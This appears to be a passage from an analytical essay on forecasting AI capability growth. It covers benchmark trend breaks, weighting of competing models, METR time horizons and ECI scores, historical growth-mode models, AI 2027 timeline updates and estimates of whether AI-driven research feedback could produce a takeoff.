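Epoch AI gives a wider interval for that date, from 162.0 to 170.8, because it allows for uncertainty in the scores, which the formula treats as exact. Epoch has 500 versions of the index, each calculated from resampled data. In each version, it identifies the frontier models, fits a line to them and uses the line and its scatter to predict a range of scores. It then pools the 500 predictions and takes the middle 90%.

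The resulting interval extends 5.5 points above the central forecast and 3.3 below it. One likely reason is that the record-setters are picked separately in each version, and they tend to be models with overestimated scores.

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167, depending on the account, and both scores are well inside the interval. This is only weak evidence that the interval has the right width, since a much wider one would also have contained the score. All 13 models used to fit the line fall inside the interval too, but they can't test it because they determined where it lies. A forecaster would need perhaps 20 or 30 new records to tell a true 90% interval from one that contains only 70% of them.

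Both methods assume that the trend continues. Epoch's published forecast ends on 1 January 2027, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.4. If growth had jumped to 27 points a year in June 2026, the trend would be at 177 by the forecast's end date. If growth had instead fallen back to 6.4 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models, the trend would be at 166. Either change would put the typical new model just outside the interval in less than seven months.

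Over longer periods the assumption matters far more. The least-squares formula gives 190 plus or minus 3.8 points for June 2028, an error of about three months' progress in either direction. A forecaster who reported only that range would be very overconfident, because a return to the slower rate would leave the frontier about 15 points lower.

### How much old data to keep after a break

Keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast, as M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007). A simplified version of the problem shows how much weight the old data should get. Suppose a forecaster has separate estimates of the old and new rates and combines them, giving the old one a weight of w. The expected squared error in the new rate is

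w²(d² + s₁²) + (1 − w)²s₂²

where d is the true change in the rate, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the old and new estimates. The error is smallest when

w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

This is always above zero, so the old rate should get some weight, though often very little. The table applies the formula to a trend that had been rising 14 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. The standard errors for the new rate are for a frontier where a new record is set every six or seven weeks.

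| Records since the break | Standard error of the new rate | Best weight on the old rate if the rate changed by 4 points a year | If it changed by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 49% | 8% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12% | 1% |

With only two records after a break, the forecaster should still give the old rate at least half the weight in the estimate, even if the pace has doubled. After a year of records, the old rate has almost no value if the change was large.

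In practice, the forecaster has to estimate d from the same few points, and an error in d gives the wrong weight. Pesaran and Timmermann found the same difficulty when the date and size of a break are unknown, and proposed averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths instead of searching for the best window. A forecaster could do that with METR's three windows.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

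The latest trend can also end before the forecast date. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that breaks arrive at random with a constant average frequency. If there are λ breaks a year on average, then

chance of at least one break in T years = 1 − e^(−λT)

| Breaks a year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 92% |

The lower frequency corresponds to one break in about four years of ECI data. The higher one would suit a forecaster who also counts the pause after GPT-4 or Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. But a frequency estimated from one event is very uncertain. The 90% interval for one break in four years runs from about 0.01 to 1.2 breaks a year, so the chance of another within two years could be anywhere from 3% to 91%.

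The forecaster also needs to say how a break in the trend would change the forecast. Suppose the ECI rises 14.2 points a year from June 2026. With no break, the frontier reaches 191 in June 2028. If a break in June 2027 doubles the rate, the frontier reaches 205, and if the break halves the rate, it reaches 184. The 21-point range between these outcomes is nearly three times the width of the least-squares interval for the same date. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the possibility of a break also raises the average forecast, because doubling adds 14 points and halving removes only 7.

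Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann developed a fuller version in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006). Their model uses past periods to estimate how long a period tends to last and how much the rate tends to differ from one to the next. It then simulates many futures in which breaks arrive at random and each new period draws its rate from the range suggested by earlier ones. The method beat several alternatives at forecasting the interest rate on US Treasury bills, a series with decades of monthly data and several breaks. With only one or two breaks in AI progress, the forecast would depend mostly on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

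Sometimes a forecaster has a reason to expect a specific break in the trend, such as the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027. If the time horizon grows from Claude Opus 4.5's level at the essay's current rate of tenfold a year, it reaches one month in May 2027. If growth instead falls to threefold a year at the end of 2026, the date moves to October 2027.

That is a delay of only five months, because most of the growth needed happens before the slowdown. A target twelve times longer, about a year of work, would be reached in June 2028 without the slowdown and in early 2030 with it. A future break in the trend matters most for distant targets, which also have the least data behind them.

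### Weighting several models

Instead of choosing one trend, a forecaster can give each a probability and combine their predictions:

combined chance = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each p is the chance of the event, for example a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, if that model is right. The weights add up to 1. Each p in the table accounts only for the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, and the starting weights are those of a forecaster who mostly trusts the long record.

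| Doubling time | Chance of one month by end of 2027 | Starting weight | Chance of 16 hours or more in April 2026 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 2% | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| 130.8 days | 95% | 30% | 23% | 31% |
| 88.6 days | Nearly 100% | 20% | 46% | 42% |

The starting weights give a combined chance of 50%. Almost all of the uncertainty is about which trend is right, since each trend alone gives a chance close to 0% or 100%. Weights of 20%, 50% and 30% on the three trends would raise the combined chance to 78%.

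To update the weights after a new result, the forecaster multiplies each one by the chance its model gave that result, then rescales them to add up to 1. The fourth column gives this chance for a measured horizon as long as Claude Mythos Preview's, assuming the same measurement error as for Claude Opus 4.5. After this one result, the fastest trend has the largest weight and the combined chance is 73%. The measurement error for Mythos was probably larger, so a careful forecaster would change the weights less.

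The weights can also come from the fit to past data. One standard formula makes each weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). For the ECI data up to December 2025, it gives 1% to the straight line, 7% to the line with one bend and 92% to the two separate lines. These weights are less decisive than they look, because they rest on only 17 AI models and compare only the curves that the forecaster thought to fit. None of the three curves includes a future break, so combining them would still understate the uncertainty. A forecaster can fix this by adding a fourth curve, with its own weight, in which the trend breaks in the future.

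People often do this weighting by judgement. Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's record horizon for the end of 2026 and later reviewed the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster than the long-run trend, and raised the median forecast from just under 20 hours to 24, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Growth at the average pace since 2023, a doubling time of 130.8 days, would have led to about 42 hours, so the forecast gave only about a one-in-five chance to growth that fast or faster.

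When models give very different forecasts, averaging them hides the differences. Suppose a forecaster gives weights of 20%, 65% and 15% to models in which ECI grows by 11.2, 14.2 and 27 points a year. Their forecasts for June 2028 are 185, 191 and 216, and the weighted average is 193.5. A planner who prepared for 193.5 would be unprepared for the 15% chance of a much higher score, so it is better to report the three forecasts and their weights than the average alone.

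### From benchmark tasks to real research work

All of these forecasts are about benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI hasn't automated more work if the best systems can complete hour-long tasks about half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still spend much of their time writing them. The essay attributes part of this shortfall in automation to people using AI too little, but most of it to limits in what the systems can do.

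In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued that AI companies' internal data now show how large this gap is. Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, had projected horizons more than 100 times longer.

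A constant gap would push back the dates in a forecast without changing its slope. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 15 months at METR's fastest rate and 2.7 years at its slowest. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

Part of the constant gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code or data, and people who already know it are much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's software. Naam accepts that benchmark times could be as much as ten times too long for this reason. Dividing 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, some of which could arise because real tasks are less clearly defined.

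The same finding changes the meaning of a one-month horizon. A task that takes an outsider 167 hours might take an experienced employee between 9 and 33 hours. A system with a one-month horizon would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to handle tasks that take the employee a month, which would take 10 to 18 months at METR's middle rate.

There is less agreement about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these four rates into rough time horizons if each task in the first group is treated as 2.8 hours long and each task in the second as 5.7.

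| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon on OpenAI's real work grew somewhat faster than METR's long-run trend at 50% success, but hardly grew at 80%. The two growth rates differ because the success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The agents complete many more of the long tasks than they did in March, but the fitted curve implies that they still fail fairly often on short ones.

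The 80% horizons are much less reliable, because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes draws on more detailed data, so a low 80% horizon is credible even if its doubling time is not. If both rates continued, agents would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029 at 50% success and around 2041 at 80%. The higher success rate matters more for forecasting when AI can do research unsupervised. A 50% success rate may be enough for an experienced researcher who can check the results and discard the failures.

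A defender of the benchmark trend could also reply that four months of data is too little to show a slowdown, and that the tasks may have changed. OpenAI warns that its researchers may delegate different work as the systems improve. Success rates will understate progress if researchers start delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn to delegate the tasks that suit AI. METR's benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

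Kwa and colleagues also looked directly for a widening gap. They rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. AI models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This is only weak evidence against Naam's claim, because even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring.

OpenAI's results also differ greatly by type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure. A single horizon averages over these differences, but a research project can stall on the kind of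 work the agents do worst.

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues test some of the work that earlier benchmarks left out. Newsroom America reports that they found continued exponential gains on tasks with checkable answers and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Forecasters can't fit a growth rate to a single round of results, but these provide a baseline for later models. Once METR has tested several generations of them, forecasters will be able to fit a separate trend for judgement.

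## From capability growth to the timing of takeoff

At METR's middle rate, one doubling every 130.8 days, the time horizon passes 167 hours (about one month of work) in September 2027 and 334 hours in January 2028. The doubling time stays the same after the one-month mark, even though a system with a one-month horizon might do much of an AI researcher's job. A single exponential gives a date for any level of capability, but it can't represent a takeoff because its growth rate is constant.

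To add a takeoff, a forecaster has to let the pace of progress depend on capability:

dC/dt = r × m(C)

Here C is capability (for example, an ECI score), r is the pace of progress human researchers would manage without AI, and m(C) is the factor by which AI of capability C multiplies that pace. If m is always 1, the score rises in a straight line. To estimate m, the forecaster has to know how much research AI systems can do at each level of capability and how much that research speeds up progress.

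Automation can speed up research very unevenly. Suppose a research project's steps have to happen in order, and AI completes some of them instantly. Automating half of the work doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. On these assumptions, most of the speedup during takeoff comes from automating the last few steps, and a benchmark trend may be of little help in predicting when AI will be able to do them.

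### Growth modes and hyperbolas

Forecasters argued about sudden accelerations long before language models existed, using the history of the world economy. The economist Robin Hanson treated that history as a series of periods. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted 54 estimates of world output, the oldest from two million years ago, with one exponential for each way of life. An old mode x₁ and a new mode x₂ combine as

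y = (x₁^a + x₂^a)^(1/a)

where y is world output and a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the two simply add up. The transition is sharper when a is larger and more gradual when it is close to zero. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry, which helped each other grow.

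| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

Hanson compares growth during the hunting era with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. If the next growth mode is faster than the current one by any of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) described the evidence for such a mode within a century as weak.

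The date of takeoff is much less certain than its speed. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for about as much growth as an earlier mode had. This gave dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072, the first two of which had already passed. Another way of counting the growth gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the date of industry's takeover moved from 2020 to 2060.

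Such a transition would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The main objection is that three ratios are a tiny sample, and one of them is based on brains rather than economies. Hanson also knew where the great transitions were before fitting them, and the earliest data are rough guesses at population. Later growth doesn't support the model either. When a new mode overtakes an old one, the formula puts the growth rate halfway between the two, which for 2020 means about 5.5% a year, but world output has grown by 3% to 4% in a typical year this century.

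The rival approach uses one law for the whole of history. Michael Kremer, an economist, argued in 1993 that more people produce more inventions, and that inventions allow the world to feed more people. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population p itself:

dp/dt = kp²

p = 1 / (k(T − t))

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite at date T. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type and put the resulting date, Friday, 13 November 2026, in their paper's title. The population growth rate instead peaked later that decade and has slowed since.

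David Roodman, in work for Open Philanthropy, built on both Kremer and Hanson. His model of world output replaces the square with an exponent estimated from the data,

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

and growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Roodman also built random shocks into the growth process, so that a plague or a burst of invention affects all later output. His central fit reached infinity in 2047. Nobody takes this literally, but it means that the pattern of the past few thousand years, if it continued, would bring explosive growth within decades.

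Hanson had also tried a hyperbola. It became infinite in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three-mode model. The three-mode model uses eight parameters and a hyperbola only two or three, but a penalty for extra parameters like BIC's would not close the gap.

Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that either account fits the undisputed facts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, and over a much shorter time. The strongest evidence against the hyperbola is that the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900, rather than continuing to rise as the hyperbola predicts. The usual explanation is that richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more inventors.

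AI could let capital replace labour. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once this is possible, because output pays for more capital, which produces more output. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are sensitive to small differences in returns to capital. If returns are slightly below 1, growth eventually settles down, and if they are slightly above 1, output goes to infinity.

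Hanson's method can suggest how large a new acceleration might be, but it doesn't explain what would cause one. Kremer's model attributes past acceleration to a feedback loop. This mechanism is useful to AI forecasters because they can check whether the loop is still intact.

### Horizons whose doublings get shorter

The same mathematics appears in forecasts of time horizons. Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 108 days, the third about 97, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

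120 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,200 days

The next table starts the clock at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and varies how quickly the doublings shrink.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | July 2027 | Never |
| 5% | May 2027 | June 2032 |
| 10% | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| 15% | February 2027 | February 2028 |

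The dates for a one-month horizon lie within five months of each other, while the dates for an infinite horizon differ by years. Data from the next few models will therefore be of little help in predicting when the curve becomes vertical, and the predicted date will depend mostly on the forecaster's assumption about the shrinkage.

An AI with an infinite horizon has at least even odds of completing a task of any length, but this doesn't imply infinite output. Horizons could become infinite without any takeoff if progress came entirely from human researchers and growing computing budgets.

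The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, assumed superexponential growth in horizons in its original forecasting model. It tied the horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for an "automated coder", a system so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the group called the weaknesses of this method huge. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon grows.

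The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. These inputs are uncertain. Using his approximate lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, would push the May 2028 date back to 2030. Using a doubling time of three and a half months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would instead bring the May 2028 date forward to November 2027.

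A third method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the methods share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, and the same few people chose the parameters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

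### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

Research requires choosing good experiments and having the computers to run them, so automated coding would not be a takeoff in itself. The group's model simulates the stage after coding is automated separately. In August the group added a delay for training a new model before a software improvement can have any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In his own forecast, Brendan Halstead, another author, also allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen delay will make this later stage take at least six months.

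AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

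*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all its authors expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They attribute the change in their forecasts to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the broad conclusion.

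These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also changed a lot in three months because of a single METR estimate for one company, and the most important evidence for that estimate is not public. If later work lowers the estimate, the forecast dates should move later.

The group also checks its scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. The scenario depicted a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they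 are combined. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The advantage of this method is that it tests many concrete predictions, including some about revenue and computing power. But scaling a whole scenario by one factor assumes that the takeoff will run at the same speed relative to the scenario as the years before it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay progress further, not counting any help from AI.

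In August, the AI-driven speed-up was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. By November, it appeared to be five months ahead. The group had estimated it from surveys and judgement, so the change is probably due as much to new information about Anthropic as to anything that happened in between.

Other forecasters also changed their minds, though not all went as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50% and warns against treating that outcome as the baseline. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress soon. According to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

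### When better software speeds up research

For research to accelerate without more people or computers, each improvement in software has to make the next one come sooner. Two forces compete. Better AI adds to research effort, but the easiest ideas go first, so each further improvement needs more effort than the last. A common growth equation includes both:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software quality, measured by how little computation it takes to reach a given capability, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures the benefit of adding more research at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, every doubling of research input yields λ/β doublings of software quality.

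If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software quality also doubles research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ/β is above 1, meaning that doubling research input more than doubles software quality, and falls if the ratio is below 1.

With β equal to 1, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last if the ratio is 1.15, as in the 1,200-day example, and 11% more if it is 0.85. The Foundation for American Innovation describes this split around 1 as a knife edge, but it matters less over the first few doublings. Starting from 120 days, five doublings take 16 months with the higher ratio and 25 months with the lower one. Either would be very fast progress, and a forecaster interested in the next two years could plan for both without knowing whether the ratio is above or below 1.

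Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, built an earlier model with this kind of loop. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the model's median estimate was 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the condition needs another step: how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities that companies could in principle measure:

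loop strength = (return to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of software quality)

If the value is above 1, progress accelerates even if human staff and computing power stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the value is below 1, progress would eventually slow unless those outside inputs kept growing.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They also find that a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. A doubling of software quality therefore adds 4.5 points, and the loop can sustain itself only if those points at least double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's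 research 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear speed-up from AI coding tools. Even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be only about 9% per point over those 16 points, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain.

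Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't currently self-sustaining but seems to be strengthening. This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research, and the estimates of algorithmic progress they cite for it vary widely. The table shows the loop strength recalculated for three of these estimates, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength if AI quadrupled research effort | If it doubled it |
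|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If the highest estimate and the staff's report were both right, the loop would already be self-sustaining. That is unlikely because the staff's report probably overstates the gain in total research effort. Inputs may also have grown much faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the result doesn't rule out a loop close to the threshold. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

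The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Early models added almost nothing to research effort, so the latest points may each add much more. At the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year, research effort would have to double about every four months to meet the threshold. Anthropic's informal staff polls suggest a similar rate, but they are very weak evidence.

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, the feedback adds to their effect, then adds a smaller amount on top of that, and so on. The total multiplies the long-run growth of software quality by at least

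1 / (1 − loop strength)

With a loop strength of 0.56, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. A strength of about 0.4 would be enough to sustain a speedup of 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that the loop matters, but it doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. However, the effect builds up gradually, so a doubling within a year suggests either a stronger loop or help from other causes.

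### Why the loop might weaken

The strength of the loop can also fall as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process and then has to wait for the rest. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the compute at first. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 2.0 times, because the other process still uses as much compute as before.

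Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with problems of this kind, where a program can check the answer with little compute, and less with designing new architectures, where checking an idea may take a large training run.

Compute for experiments is another possible limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If a thousand automated researchers share the computers that a hundred people used before, many of their ideas will have to wait to be tested. Researchers have tried to estimate how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

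Better algorithms may not help much without larger training runs either, because many recent improvements work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms stop raising capability once A reaches T. Real algorithms probably depend less strictly on scale. They may suit large training runs partly because developers expected to have more compute and designed for it.

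METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, according to thezvi, saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiments would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR also said it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is a reason to take continued acceleration during 2027 seriously, but it provides little evidence about later years.

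Over longer periods, money can ease some of these limits. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers and data, which produce more capable models. This economic loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. It also depends on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

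### Three readings of faster progress

Forecasters who agree that progress has sped up can still expect very different takeoffs. The next table starts from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026 and assumes that the whole frontier then sped up by as much as METR estimated Anthropic had. Public scores don't show such a speedup so far, so the rows are scenarios rather than forecasts.

| Reading | Points a year from June 2026 | Score of 200 | Pace at that point |
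|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 14.2 | January 2029 | 14.2 |
| Lasting new rate | 27 | October 2027 | 27 |
| Temporary boost | 27 for one year, then 14.2 | March 2028 | 14.2 |
| Self-reinforcing loop | 27, doubling every 30 points | May 2027 | 64 |

If the new rate lasts, AI will reach capability thresholds sooner, but the rate alone does not give a date for takeoff. The forecaster still has to say which level of capability would automate research, and whether the loop strength would exceed 1 at that level. If the level were an ECI score of 200, a takeoff could start in October 2027. But if the loop strength stayed below 1, progress would just continue at its higher pace. In that case, the slope should stay steady across several generations of models, and progress should slow when companies stop adding staff and computers, because the feedback only amplifies what those inputs contribute.

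A temporary boost brings every later date forward by a fixed amount, about ten months in this example. Any takeoff that depends on reaching a certain capability comes earlier by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. Signs of a temporary boost would be gains that come mostly from things with a ceiling, such as chip efficiency, or from a change that companies can't repeat. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of compute for AI coding is a possible example, since a share can't exceed 100%. After the boost ended, records would return to the old slope but stay above the old line.

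Of the three, only the self-reinforcing loop produces a takeoff by itself. In the table, the pace has more than doubled again by the time the score reaches 200, and the formula becomes infinite in January 2028. In reality some limit would slow growth before then, so the date marks when the model stops being usable. If the pace doubled every 60 points instead of every 30, that date would move to August 2029. The takeoff date is therefore sensitive to the assumed feedback, as it is with superexponential horizons.

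This loop would take a while to show up in ECI scores. After six months, the frontier would be less than 3 points above where it would be at a steady 27 points a year, and that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in many individual scores. After a year, the gap would be about 15 points and progress would be three times as fast as at the start. A forecaster who waited for clear evidence from the trend would therefore have little time left before the most dramatic changes.

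Measuring the loop itself could give earlier warning. A self-reinforcing loop requires each ECI point to add more research effort than the last, until the gain passes the threshold of roughly 15%. Companies could test this by giving similar teams different models and comparing the teams' progress on the same computing budget. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. If algorithmic efficiency began to grow faster but those inputs did not, that would favour the self-reinforcing loop over the other two readings.

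In a 2025 pilot study, before its investigation, METR asked experts and superforecasters (highly accurate forecasters) how likely effective compute was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's findings should raise these estimates, but a doubling of the rate at one company is weaker evidence than a rate that keeps rising after it doubles.

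A loop could also be self-reinforcing only on narrow tasks. AI systems might rapidly improve at work that programs can check, such as optimising algorithms, but improve more slowly at work that depends on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. Benchmarks would then show a takeoff well before most of the economy did, unless the narrow systems discovered something more general, such as a way for models to learn efficiently from experience while in use.
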